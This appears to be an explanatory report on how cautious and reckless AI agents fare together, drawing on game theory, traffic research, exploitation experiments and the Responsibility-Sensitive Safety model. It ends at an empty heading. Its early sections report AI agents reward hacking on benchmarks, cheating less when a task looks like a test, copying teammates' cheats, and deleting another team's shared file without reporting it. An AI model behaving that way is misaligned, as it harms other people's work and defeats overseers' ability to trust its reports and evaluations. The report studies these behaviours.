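# Mixed populations of cautious and reckless AI agents: exploitation, influence and adoption thresholds

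## Cautious agents, reckless agents and the three questions about them

In a mixed population of AI agents, some agents accept delay, expense or a failed task to avoid doing harm, and others do not. Such agents already share roads, markets and computer networks with each other and with people. How they fare is a question for game theory as much as for engineering, and an ordinary traffic situation illustrates most of it. Two cars approach from opposite ends of a street where parked vans leave room for only one. If both drive on, they may collide. If one waits, both get through, and the one that waited loses about ten seconds. Suppose one of them is a self-driving car that always waits, and the other driver knows this.

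London has many such streets, and in September 2026 Uber and the British start-up Wayve were testing autonomous cars there. The Irish Times' *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London’s narrow streets* (2026) compares the city's medieval layout to a maze. The cars still had people at the wheel, according to the headline of CBS News' *Uber robotaxis hit London's streets, but with humans still behind the wheel* (2026). A *transition*, as used here, is a period like this one, possibly long, in which agents that put safety first have arrived and agents that do not are still around.

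### Disposition, capability and safety

An agent's *disposition* is its settled tendency to accept or avoid a risk of harm when avoiding it means losing time, money or success at the task. A *cautious agent* gives up some payoff to lower the risk of harm. A *reckless agent* accepts a higher risk, to itself or to others, for the sake of payoff. Neither word implies a motive. A driver who pushes through a gap in traffic may be late for work, and a car that waits may do so because an engineer set one parameter high. The *share* of the population that is cautious, *p*, runs from 0 to 1. Traffic researchers use the *penetration rate*, the share of cars that are automated, which equals *p* only if every automated car is cautious and no human driver is.

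Caution, capability and actual safety are three different things. A cautious driver may wait at every narrowing and still misjudge a gap and scrape the car, or may stop so abruptly that the car behind hits them. A reckless driver with quick reflexes may go years without an accident. Capability also changes how much an agent's disposition matters. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a warning from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that cheating could have worse consequences as models become more capable, even if they cheat no more often, because they could find methods that do more damage and are harder to detect.

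### How much current AI agents differ

AI agents now on the market differ widely in how often they cheat, the part of their disposition that is easiest to count. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026, includes a test of *reward hacking*, which means getting a task marked as done by a shortcut instead of doing it properly. The score is the percentage of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026) reports 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

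Some of the behavior the test counts is reckless in the sense defined above. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent told to free up space in a build cache, a store of files shared by several teams. The agent completed its task by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, so the harm fell on that team, and it filed no report. Faisal also gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which is a reason not to read too much into small differences, but a gap between 4% and 50% is too large for the same caution to apply. The developer's name is not enough to predict an agent's disposition either, since Google's newer Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0% and 19.5%, far below Gemini 3.8 Flash.

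Whether such a score captures a settled tendency is less certain. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which its author calls very tentative, on a task that tempts agents to cheat. Adding a line to the prompt to say that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed (57% to 53%). If that result holds up, a low score on a recognisable test may understate how much a model cheats elsewhere. An agent's cheating can also depend on its teammates. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, in which agents that rarely cheated alone mostly did so after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 94% followed. AISI also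 treats the cheating rates from its own evaluations as lower bounds, because the automated monitor it uses may miss cases.

Cheating on tasks is only one aspect of disposition. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified public complaints about AI agents. A language model sorted them into categories, placing some complaints in more than one. Only 6.0% concern reward hacking, while 17.2% concern destructive actions and 43.4% concern "overeagerness". An agent could score near zero for cheating and still do far more than its user wanted, including to other people's files.

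### Three questions, one game

The street with the parked vans raises three separate questions. Who gains when a cautious car meets a reckless one? How much harm happens on the street as a whole? Which kind of car becomes more common over the years? A bad answer to one question does not imply a bad answer to the others. A small game shows why cautious cars that lose every encounter are not necessarily useless or bound to disappear.

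The table gives the *payoffs*, which are what each car gets from each outcome, in seconds lost. Car A's payoff comes first in each cell. If both wait, either may eventually go first, so each loses five seconds on average. If both go, they brake, reverse and sometimes collide. The 30-second figure includes both the delay and any damage, expressed as time.

| | Car B waits | Car B goes |
|---|---|---|
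| **Car A waits** | −5, −5 | −10, 0 |
| **Car A goes** | 0, −10 | −30, −30 |

A *best response* is the choice that gives one side the best result against a particular choice by the other. If the other car waits, the best response is to go, which loses no time instead of five seconds. If the other car goes, the best response is to wait, which loses ten seconds instead of 30. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of choices in which each is a best response to the other, so neither side can do better by changing its choice alone. This game has three. In two of them, one car goes and the other waits. In the third, each car waits with a probability of 80%. Game theorists call a game with payoffs in this order "chicken" or "hawk-dove".

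Two strangers cannot tell from the table which equilibrium they are in. The self-driving car that always waits removes this doubt, so the other driver's best response is always to go, and the cautious car loses ten seconds at each such meeting. This is *exploitation*, where a reckless agent gains from a cautious agent's caution at that agent's expense.

Evolutionary game theory, which John Maynard Smith and George Price founded in 1973 with a study of contests between animals, can be used to study which kind of agent becomes more common. The theory does not require anyone to reason about best responses. *Evolutionary game theory* (Han, 2023) explains that it treats payoff as fitness, which depends on who else is in the population as well as on the agent's own strategy. For cars and software, "fitness" has to mean something like sales, because buyers, developers and users drop what does badly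 and copy what does well. The simplest rule for this process is the *replicator dynamics*, under which a strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population's average.

Suppose that every car on the street either always waits or always goes, and that cars meet at random. (Real populations often show some *assortment*, meaning that members meet their own kind more often than chance would predict.) A cautious car meets another cautious car with probability *p*, so it loses 5*p* + 10(1 − *p*) seconds on average. A reckless car loses nothing against cautious cars and 30 seconds against its own kind, for an average of 30(1 − *p*) seconds. Suppose also that one in ten meetings between reckless cars ends in a collision.

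| Cautious share | Collisions per 1,000 meetings | Average loss, cautious car | Average loss, reckless car | Kind that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 7.5 s | 15 s | cautious |
| 80% | 4 | 6 s | 6 s | neither |
| 90% | 1 | 5.5 s | 3 s | reckless |

In every row, a cautious car that meets a reckless one loses ten seconds and the reckless one loses nothing, so the answer to the question about encounters never changes. The answer about harm does change, with collisions falling from 25 to 1 as the cautious share rises. As for spread, caution gains ground when the street is dangerous, because reckless cars keep running into each other, and loses ground when it is safe, because a reckless car nearly always finds the way clear. The population settles at 80% cautious, where both kinds do equally well. Everyone would lose least, five seconds a meeting, on a street with only cautious cars,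 but recklessness would also have the greatest advantage there.

A strategy is *evolutionarily stable* if, once it is common, a small number of agents using another strategy cannot displace it. Always waiting fails this test, as the last row of the table suggests. Always going also fails, because a lone cautious car among reckless ones loses ten seconds per meeting, while the reckless cars lose 30 when they meet each other. A third strategy passes: obeying a sign that gives priority to one direction, so that cars go when they have priority and wait when they do not. Cars that obey the sign lose five seconds on average and never collide with each other. Among them, a car that always goes loses 15 seconds on average and a car that always waits loses 7.5. The sign gives both drivers the same way to tell who should wait, without changing the width of the street or the time lost in a crash.

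The gap between what is good for the population and what spreads in it also appears in Han's model of companies racing to develop AI, in which companies either take safety precautions or skip them. If skipping them doubles the speed of development and carries a risk of disaster below 50%, skipping is better for the model's population and also spreads. When the risk is above about 83%, taking precautions is better and spreads unaided. Between those two figures, taking precautions would be better for the population, but skipping them spreads.

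### Three kinds of threshold

People who ask how many cautious agents are "enough" may mean one of three quantities. The *adoption threshold* is the share above which cautious agents do better than reckless ones and so become more common. The *influence threshold* is the share at which the system's behaviour changes markedly even though no agent's disposition does, as when a few steady cars hold back the traffic behind them. The *conformity tipping point* is the number or fraction of *committed agents*, which never change their choice, needed to flip the choices of others who copy the majority.

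The street in the example has no adoption threshold, because caution does better than recklessness there only when fewer than 80% of the cars are cautious. A threshold appears when caution does better the more common it is, and its position depends on the payoffs. The example also leaves out *influence*, which is a change in other agents' behavior caused by the presence of cautious ones. Each car in the example behaves as it always did, but real drivers and real agents adapt. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which a small fraction of bots acting at random improved coordination among people on a network, and models in which a few unconditional cooperators were enough to keep cooperation stable.

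### Why traffic, and where the comparison is weak

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from road traffic. Automated cars already drive on public streets, and researchers have large sets of recorded journeys and several standard simulators, which *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) surveys. Road encounters are short and repeated, and researchers can count crashes and near-misses. These encounters also fit game theory well. According to *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025), researchers often model junctions without signals as a game about who goes first. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) describes a Norwegian study of zebra crossings whose model makes predictions that a roadside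 observer can check. In the model, the cyclist moves first and can yield, ride across or get off and walk, and the driver then yields or drives on.

Rahmani and colleagues point out that popular traffic simulators usually move the surrounding cars by simple rules or replay recorded journeys. A replayed driver cannot learn that the car ahead always gives way, so a simulation of that kind will not show exploitation or influence, however many cautious cars it contains.

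Applying results about cars to software agents requires even more care. Drivers can't see each other's intentions, but they can see speed, position and often the make of the car, which is how a reputation for always waiting could form. A software agent may not know which model it is dealing with, so a habitual yielder is harder to identify and to reward. Drivers also share a law, and the priority sign shows how much that can affect behaviour. Agents trading messages or editing the same files have little equivalent. Han and colleagues add that most modelling treats artificial agents as independent, when agents that belong to one company may act together. A fleet of robotaxis could already do this, and thousands of copies of one program are even more likely to.

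Physical space may matter most. A car that forces its way through a gap risks damage to its own bodywork, which the 30 seconds in the payoff table represent. When an agent deletes a file from a shared cache, the loss falls on another team. Suppose that most of the harm from two reckless agents meeting fell on outsiders in this way, so that each agent lost eight seconds instead of 30. Going would then be the best response whatever the other agent did. An agent that went would lose nothing instead of five seconds against one that waits, and eight seconds instead of ten against one that goes. The game would become the prisoner's dilemma instead of chicken. Always going would be evolutionarily stable, and under the replicator dynamics the cautious share would shrink towards zero from any starting point below 100%.

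## Exploitation: what happens to an agent known to yield

On the street with the parked vans, a car that always waits loses ten seconds whenever it meets a driver who knows its habit. That result depends on one set of payoffs and an assumption about what the other driver knows. Replacing the numerical payoffs with variables shows which features of the situation produce exploitation. Experiments and road data give some idea of how often those features occur together.

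### The hawk-dove game

Biologists use the hawk-dove game to describe two animals contesting a resource of value *V*, such as a patch of territory. A *hawk* fights until it wins or gets hurt. A *dove* retreats as soon as the other animal attacks. When two hawks meet, each is equally likely to win *V* or to be injured and lose *C*, so each gets (*V* − *C*)/2 on average. The table gives the payoff to the animal in the left-hand column.

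| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | (*V* − *C*)/2 | *V* |
| **Dove** | 0 | *V*/2 |

Let *h* be the fraction of hawks in a population whose members meet at random. A dove then averages (1 − *h*)*V*/2, and a hawk averages *h*(*V* − *C*)/2 + (1 − *h*)*V*. Setting the two equal and doubling both sides gives

(1 − *h*)*V* = *h*(*V* − *C*) + 2(1 − *h*)*V*,

which simplifies to *h* = *V*/*C*. When *C* exceeds *V*, hawks spread if they are rarer than this and decline if they are more common. When *C* is less than *V*, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, as in the example of the shared cache, and doves die out.

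The street example fits this form. A waiting car loses ten seconds at worst. Relative to that outcome, the prize is ten seconds and losing a fight sets a car back 50. Hawks therefore make up 10/50 of the population, which matches the 20% share of reckless cars found earlier.

The same fraction determines whether a single driver does better by pushing through or yielding. If the driver believes that the oncoming car will yield with probability *y*, pushing through is better when *y* is greater than 1 − *V*/*C*, which is 80% in the street example. The worse the crash, the more certain the driver has to be. If losing a fight meant losing 10,000 seconds, a little under three hours, the driver would have to be 99.9% sure.

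A driver who knows that the other car never fights gains *V* by pushing and *V*/2 by yielding. *C* doesn't affect either payoff because no fight will take place. The prospect of a terrible crash therefore protects a car that might fight, but not one that is certain to yield. On the street, a cautious car that every other driver recognises loses ten seconds per meeting instead of an average of six.

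### The case for expecting exploitation

Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, applied this reasoning to pedestrians. On most streets, people on foot let cars go first even when they have the right of way, because a collision would hurt them far more than the driver, and the driver may be drunk or not looking. A self-driving car that obeys the law removes that doubt. As long as it has room to brake, a pedestrian can step out and rely on it to stop, and a cyclist can ride in the middle of the lane. Millard-Ball therefore expects such cars to be slow in dense city centres. They might also cut in front of each other, each relying on the other to brake.

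Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* summarises three futures that Millard-Ball considers. Pedestrians might take over city centres, with cars dropping their passengers at the edge. Governments might respond with fences and fines. Or people might keep driving themselves, because they value the advantage of being feared by pedestrians more than the time they would save by not driving.

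The argument, for pedestrians and drivers alike, has four premises:

1. The other party can tell that it is facing a cautious agent.
2. The cautious agent yields every time.
3. Yielding hands the other party a real gain.
4. The other party pays nothing for it later.

If all four hold, pushing is the best response at every meeting. People still may not push, since they often pass up gains out of decency or habit.

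### Payoffs with exploitation built in

*How Can Autonomous Road Vehicles Coexist with Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Bitar, Watling and Romano, 2022) models an encounter in which two vehicles contest priority, which is worth 1 to the vehicle that gets it. Each can *facilitate*, by following the right-of-way convention, or *escalate*, by trying to force its way through. If both facilitate, each gets priority half of the time, worth 0.5 on average. A vehicle that escalates against a facilitating one gets the full 1. The model subtracts a penalty for burdens such as fuel, delay and the driver's attention. This penalty is larger for a vehicle that escalates, and smaller for automated cars because they have no driver to tire.

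| Encounter | Automated car's payoff | Human driver's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Two automated cars | 0.05 | |
| Automated car and human driver | −0.2 | 0.35 |
| Two human drivers | | −0.15 |

When two vehicles of the same kind meet, each escalates half of the time at equilibrium, so the first and last rows show averages over the four equally likely outcomes. When a human driver meets an automated car, the human always escalates and the car always facilitates. The human driver's payoff is therefore 0.5 higher against an automated car than against another human, and the automated car's payoff is 0.25 lower against a human than against another automated car.

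Bitar and colleagues assumed this exploitation rather than measured it. When two vehicles both escalate, convention eventually settles who goes first, so each should get a reward of 0.5 on average. When one is driven by a human and the other is automated, the model raises the human's reward to 0.8 and cuts the automated car's to 0.2, to reflect earlier findings that people push machines into yielding.

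Everything else in the mixed encounter depends on that change. With the changed reward, a human driver facing an automated car that escalates gets −0.35 by escalating too and −0.4 by giving way, so escalating is always better, though only slightly. With the original reward of 0.5, escalating would bring −0.65. The encounter would then be an ordinary game of chicken, and in one of its equilibria the automated car would escalate and the human driver would give way. That equilibrium would be possible with any reward below 0.75. The payoffs can be used to calculate what each side would lose through exploitation, but they are not evidence that exploitation happens.

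### Experiments on whether people take the gain

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) provides some of that evidence, from nine online experiments with nearly 2,000 people. Each participant played one game, once, for money, and knew whether the other player was an anonymous person or an AI agent. In the first set of games, the AI agent copied the choices people had made in the same role.

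In the Trust game, the first player can stop at once, which leaves both players with 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player then chooses between 70 points for each of them and 100 points for the second player alone. A point was worth two US cents. Of the second players who were trusted, 75% chose the equal split with a person and 34% with an AI agent.

| Game | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI agent |
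|---|---|---|
| Trust (second player) | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity (final decision) | 43% | 22% |

People treated the AI agent worse when they gained from it. Distrust does not explain the gap, since 79% of second players in the Trust game had expected a person to cooperate and 83% had expected the AI agent to. A wish to beat machines does not explain it either. In the stag hunt, a player who defects against a cooperative partner finishes ahead of the partner but earns less than by cooperating, and the small difference in how players treated people and AI agents there was not statistically significant.

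In the Reciprocity game, which Karpus and colleagues designed for the study, the second player gives up a safe payoff to let the first player divide a larger one. The first player can split it evenly or keep all of it, so the game isolates the exploitation of a kindness. Players who kept everything felt significantly less guilty when the second player was an AI agent.

Chicken is the game closest to driving. If both players gave way, each got 70 points. If one pushed and the other gave way, the one who pushed got 100 and the other got 20. If both pushed, neither got anything. The AI agent gave way about 69% of the time, so pushing earned about 69 points on average and giving way about 55. The same was true against people. Most participants passed up the extra points against both, but more did so when playing a person.

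Karpus and colleagues then repeated two of the games with different descriptions of the AI agent. In one description, the agent earned money for an institution. The Trust result held, but the evidence for the effect is weakest in chicken, the game most like road traffic, because more people cooperated with the AI agent than before. Karpus and colleagues attribute this partly to weaker exploitation and partly to greater caution among participants during the COVID-19 pandemic.

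How people treat AI agents also varies by country. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, ran the Trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared them with 604 Americans from the earlier study. In the Trust game, 66% of Japanese second players shared with a person and 56% with an AI agent. In the prisoner's dilemma, Japanese players' rates of cooperation with people and with AI agents were within a percentage point of each other.

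Neither difference was statistically significant, but the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it observed, so exploitation in Japan may be weak rather than absent. There is better evidence, at least for the Trust game, that exploitation is weaker in Japan than in the United States. Japanese participants who had exploited an AI agent rated their guilt at 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 for Americans. It is unclear whether guilt stopped other Japanese participants from exploiting the agent, since the study shows only a correlation.

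A more recent experiment had a different result on trust. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) describes a study with five games in which ChatGPT made some of the decisions. People who knew this cooperated less and trusted less. Distrust would help the machine on a narrow street, because a driver who expects the oncoming car not to yield should wait, but it would hurt the machine in a prisoner's dilemma, because a player who expects the other to defect has even less reason to cooperate.

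### Which drivers push, and against which cars

*Understanding Human-machine Cooperation in Game-theoretical Driving Scenarios amid Mixed Traffic* (Zhang, Awad and colleagues, 2024) studied games in which the opponent has a driving style, unlike the opponent in economic games. In an online survey, drivers decided what to do in two kinds of traffic situation. One was a game of chicken, and the other was a public goods game, in which everyone benefits if all contribute but each does better by holding back. The other vehicle was automated or human-driven, and its style was aggressive or conservative.

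Participants defected more often when the other vehicle drove conservatively. The effect was pronounced with automated vehicles and in the game of chicken. Automation by itself made less difference, since only participants with a moderate driving style defected more against automated vehicles than against human-driven ones. Drivers seem to respond to how a car behaves at least as much as to what is driving it. The result for moderate drivers also suggests that ordinary drivers, not just habitually reckless ones, may take advantage of a cautious car when it seems safe to do so.

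In *Game-theoretic Strategies in Mixed Traffic*, Zhang, Wu and Mubbala observed drivers in a simulator rather than asking what they would do, and again found that conservative automated cars were more likely to be exploited. Human drivers became more passive alongside aggressive automated cars, but they also made riskier manoeuvres, with less time to spare before a collision.

*Behavioral adaptation in mixed traffic* (2026) reports a Penn State simulator experiment in which 36 people drove in traffic that was 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% defensive automated cars. The researchers classed the drivers as aggressive, moderate or defensive. They counted how often each driver turned left without yielding and measured how much distance the driver kept from other vehicles when changing lanes.

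As the share rose, aggressive drivers took more advantage of the automated cars in both situations, but moderate drivers did so only when changing lanes. Defensive drivers did not change significantly in either. The 36 participants were divided among three styles, so the groups may have been too small to reveal an effect on defensive drivers. Still, a fleet of yielding cars may mostly embolden the drivers who already take the most risk, which is worse for safety than the same effect spread evenly across all drivers.

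### Recognising a cautious car

Drivers can usually recognise a robotaxi. Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, point out that sensors on the roof and body distinguish the Jaguars of the robotaxi company Waymo and the Fords that the ride-hailing company Lyft used for its tests. Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025), in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, cite a field experiment in which people followed an automated car differently only when they could see that it was automated.

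A driver who knows that a car is automated may still not know whether it will yield. Rahmani and colleagues describe a Dutch experiment in which drivers merged abruptly in front of a car they believed was automated, a sign of possible exploitation. Other researchers objected that such reactions depend on how much the driver trusts the technology, regardless of how the car behaves. In their account, only drivers who trust automated cars follow them more closely. The Waymo and Lyft cars also drove differently, so a driver's experience with one company's cars may be a poor guide to another's.

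### Cars that do not always yield

Waymo's cars now fit the premise less well because the company has made them more assertive, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025). One pedestrian said a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had passed the front of it on a crosswalk. Futurism reports that Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said the company wanted the cars to be "confidently assertive" because their earlier caution had caused disruptions. His explanation shows that an operator can find too much yielding disruptive enough to change it. It doesn't show that other drivers were exploiting the cars, since a car that is slow to pull out can hold up traffic without anyone taking advantage of it.

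Data from before that change showed some variation. Chung and colleagues analysed 7,636 lane changes from Waymo's public recordings. They sorted the behaviour of the car changing lanes, and of the car behind it in the new lane, into a cooperative and a "defective" group. In both roles, a higher proportion of automated cars than of human-driven cars fell into the cooperative group. But the method groups cars by features such as how long the lane change took, and the researchers say the labels are open to interpretation.

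Stopping distance also limits exploitation. Millard-Ball's pedestrian is safe only if the car has room to stop, so even a car that has always yielded will hit someone who steps out too late. Some designers would deliberately discourage pedestrians from taking advantage of yielding cars, and Bitar and colleagues list proposals that range from loud sirens to a small programmed chance of a collision.

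### What the other driver gains

An agent's habit of yielding can greatly benefit others while such agents are rare, but hold everyone up when they are common. In a simulation of a motorway entrance in *Agent-Agnostic Centralized Training for Decentralized Multi-Agent Cooperative Driving* (2024), automated cars without a special controller queue on the slip road until they can merge safely. When these cars make up only 5% of traffic, human drivers get past them by forcing cars on the motorway to slow down. As the automated share grows, the queue eventually fills the merging lane and traps the human drivers too. At 80% automated cars, only about 30% of the vehicles on the slip road get through.

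Real lane changes offer less temptation than those in the simulation. Chung and colleagues estimated both cars' payoffs from their recorded movements and checked for *social dilemmas*, where what is good for one car conflicts with what is good for both. They found that the car moving over faced a dilemma in about 4% of lane changes and the car behind in about 11%. Most were stag hunts or prisoner's dilemmas, and chicken was rare.

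In a stag hunt, a driver who is sure the other will cooperate does best by cooperating too, so a reputation for yielding is harmless or even helpful. Only chicken and the prisoner's dilemma reward a driver for pushing against a known yielder. Chung and colleagues warn that their work is mainly about method because the recordings contain inaccuracies. Their percentages also describe lane changes that took place, in which one car had already begun to move over, so they may be a poor guide to crosswalks or narrow streets.

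### What pushing costs later

*Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023) reports an online experiment in which 150 pairs of people played ten rounds together, rather than a one-shot game. The players drove small robot cars over the internet towards each other along a single road. The faster a player reached the far end, the larger the payment, up to $1.50 a round. Leaving the road to let the other car pass cut a player's speed by 75%, but if neither player did so, the cars collided.

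With manual driving and no way to send messages, one player gave way to the other in 34.6% of rounds, and the cars crashed in 10.7%. With automatic braking, which stopped a car once when it came too close to an obstacle, one player gave way in 48.6% of rounds. The braking slowed the encounter and gave players time to see what the other intended. With automatic steering, which swerved both cars off the road at the last moment, the rate fell to 4.7%, because nearly everyone drove straight on and relied on the system to swerve.

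The payoffs explain the difference. Let *b* be the benefit of a clear run and *c* the cost of swerving. If both players drive straight on, they get nothing when steering by hand and *b* − *c\** with automatic steering, where *c\** is the cost of an automatic swerve. If *c\** is no greater than *c*, driving straight on is at least as good as giving way whatever the other player does. Combining automatic steering with braking made an automatic swerve costlier than a manual one, and players then gave way about as often as with braking alone.

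No player faced an automated opponent, and both cars in a pair had the same equipment, so the experiment did not measure how people exploit cautious machines. It tested only the effect of removing the risk of a crash, which a car that always yields also does for the driver who meets it. With messaging available, players earned about 65 cents a round with automatic steering and 56 cents without, but automatic steering ended the practice of taking turns. When the researchers switched it off after five rounds, players did not go back to giving way in the remaining five. If drivers carry habits from robotaxis to other people's cars in the same way, some of the harm from pushing will fall on human drivers who never met a robotaxi.

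On real roads, pushing a cautious car to yield can also cause a crash. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026. In 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in six of those the Waymo was yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle. Many of the drivers behind were probably inattentive rather than trying to gain anything. But the six crashes show that a cautious car can be hit when it brakes to yield, so a driver who cuts in and forces a robotaxi to stop may drive away without damage while the next car runs into the back of the robotaxi.

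The cars have stayed safe overall despite such crashes. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2026) reports that they had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four American cities, counting only crashes that people would normally report to the police. A cautious car can therefore lose its turn at many junctions and still be much less likely to crash than a human driver.

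### From the laboratory to the road

In Karpus and colleagues' chicken game, pushing was the better choice once a player was more than 40% sure that the other would give way, and a wrong guess cost at most 20 points, or 40 cents. A driver who guesses wrong can lose a car or a life, so by the rule derived from *V* and *C*, that driver should push only when almost certain that the other will give way. How often people push in an online game is therefore weak evidence of how often they will push at a junction, even if the preference behind it is the same.

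Two other differences point towards less exploitation on roads. No person lost anything when the AI agent lost points in the Japanese and American games, whereas a robotaxi often has a passenger who is delayed when other drivers exploit it. Karpus and colleagues cite research in which people shared more with a computer when its earnings went to a person. Physical surroundings may also matter. *Realism drives interpersonal reciprocity but yields to AI-assisted egocentrism* (Shirado et al., 2025) compared real robot cars with virtual ones in 120 pairs of players. Realism encouraged people to reciprocate, but AI assistance overrode the effect.

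People are more likely to exploit an agent when they are certain they can get away with it. The largest gap between people and AI agents, 41 percentage points, appeared in the Trust game, where the second player already knew that the first had cooperated and ran no risk by taking everything. A driver who meets a robotaxi standing at a stop sign is in nearly the same position. Turning left across the path of a moving car is closer to the game of chicken, because the driver must rely on the car to slow down. This may be why moderate drivers in the Penn State simulator took advantage of automated cars when changing lanes but not when turning left, though the experiment did not test that explanation.

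The clearest account of exploitation on a real road comes from InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It's Not Just Her*, in which a driver says she goes first at a stop sign when it is a Waymo's turn, because in her experience Waymos wait longer. This is a TikTok anecdote, so it cannot show how common the habit is. Rahmani and colleagues used recordings of Waymo and Lyft cars to study the same type of junction, where every approach has a stop sign. Automated cars kept larger safety margins than human drivers, and human drivers behaved more consistently towards them than towards each other. That could mean that drivers found the automated cars easy to predict and took turns in an orderly way, but it could also mean that drivers consistently went first.

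Rahmani and colleagues also warn that very conservative driving can surprise people and create danger. Making the cars less conservative can do the same. A driver who learned at one stop sign that Waymos always wait may still expect them to wait after a software update has made them quicker to go. If both cars then pull out, they can collide.

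## Conditional caution: giving way without being exploited

A driver who pushes in front of a robotaxi relies on it to yield no matter what the driver does. An agent can remove that certainty and still be careful through *conditional caution*, which means making its concessions depend on how the other party behaves or has behaved.

Suppose cars are queuing for a motorway exit. A driver speeds past them in the next lane and tries to squeeze in ahead of a self-driving car. A car that yields unconditionally drops back to make room. A car that retaliates closes the gap and keeps going even as the driver moves across, which may cause a crash. A conditionally cautious car keeps its place but brakes if the driver moves across anyway.

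If the car keeps its place, it deters only drivers who are unsure what it will do. A driver who knows that it always brakes in the end can push in as easily as before. To deter that driver, the car has to respond later in a way that leaves the driver worse off for pushing in, without causing a crash. Similarly, a software agent that loses a file from a shared cache can stop sharing space with the agent that deleted it. Deleting that agent's files in return would harm a team of people who had no part in the first deletion.

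Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) specifies when the car must brake, and Stackelberg punishment sets the driver's penalty afterwards.

### When the car must brake

RSS is a mathematical version of the legal duty to take reasonable care. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. It starts with following distance. Imagine that the car in front suddenly brakes hard. The car behind takes a moment to react, and in the worst case it is still accelerating during that moment. It then brakes less sharply than the car in front. The safe distance *d* is the smallest gap that prevents a collision:

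*d* = *vt* + *at*²/2 + (*v* + *at*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*)

Here *v* is the speed of the rear car and *u* the speed of the front car. The rear car's response time is *t*, its greatest acceleration during that time is *a*, and its weakest braking afterwards is *b*. *B* is the hardest braking assumed for the front car. Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with *t* = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2, *b* = 4 and *B* = 8 metres per second squared.

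| Part of the formula | What it measures | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| *vt* + *at*²/2 | Distance the rear car covers before braking | 10.3 |
| (*v* + *at*)²/(2*b*) | Distance it then needs to stop | 55.1 |
| *u*²/(2*B*) | Distance the front car covers while stopping | −25.0 |
| *d* | Safe distance | 40.4 |

The result depends on the braking assumptions. The rear car would need only 12.8 metres if it could always brake as hard as the front one, but 65.4 metres if it had to allow for the front car stopping instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that such extreme caution would prevent normal traffic flow, and they want regulators to set the values.

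A gap of 40 metres leaves plenty of room for a queue-jumper. While the two cars are in separate lanes, the sideways distance between them keeps them safe. The queue-jumper's movement across the lane creates the danger, so under RSS the queue-jumper must stop it. The other car may at first carry on. If the queue-jumper keeps coming, the other car must brake or steer away, even though it is in the right, because RSS also requires a car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. The same principle, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put as "Right-of-way is given, not taken," covers a car with a green light that finds another car stuck in the junction.

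They also prove that there will be no collisions if every car follows the rules. Two cars can collide only after the distance between them becomes unsafe. If both respond properly from the moment it does, they either return to a safe distance or stop closing in on each other before they touch. The argument then repeats from the next safe moment. It applies to each pair of cars separately, and the duties never conflict, because a car that must brake for several others can apply the strongest braking required.

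The proof holds only if both cars in each pair comply. A lone compliant car can avoid hitting the car ahead, provided that car doesn't brake harder than *B*, but it can't stop the car behind from hitting it. On a motorway with cars on every side, it may have nowhere to go. It can be sure only that it won't cause an accident, not that it will never be in one. Even this can require harsh braking, and *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) mentions reduced comfort and higher fuel use.

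RSS does little to discourage the queue-jumper. After a collision, RSS can assign responsibility to whoever failed to respond properly, as *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) explains. But if the cautious car brakes in time, there is no collision and the queue-jumper keeps the place it took.

### Making the driver pay later

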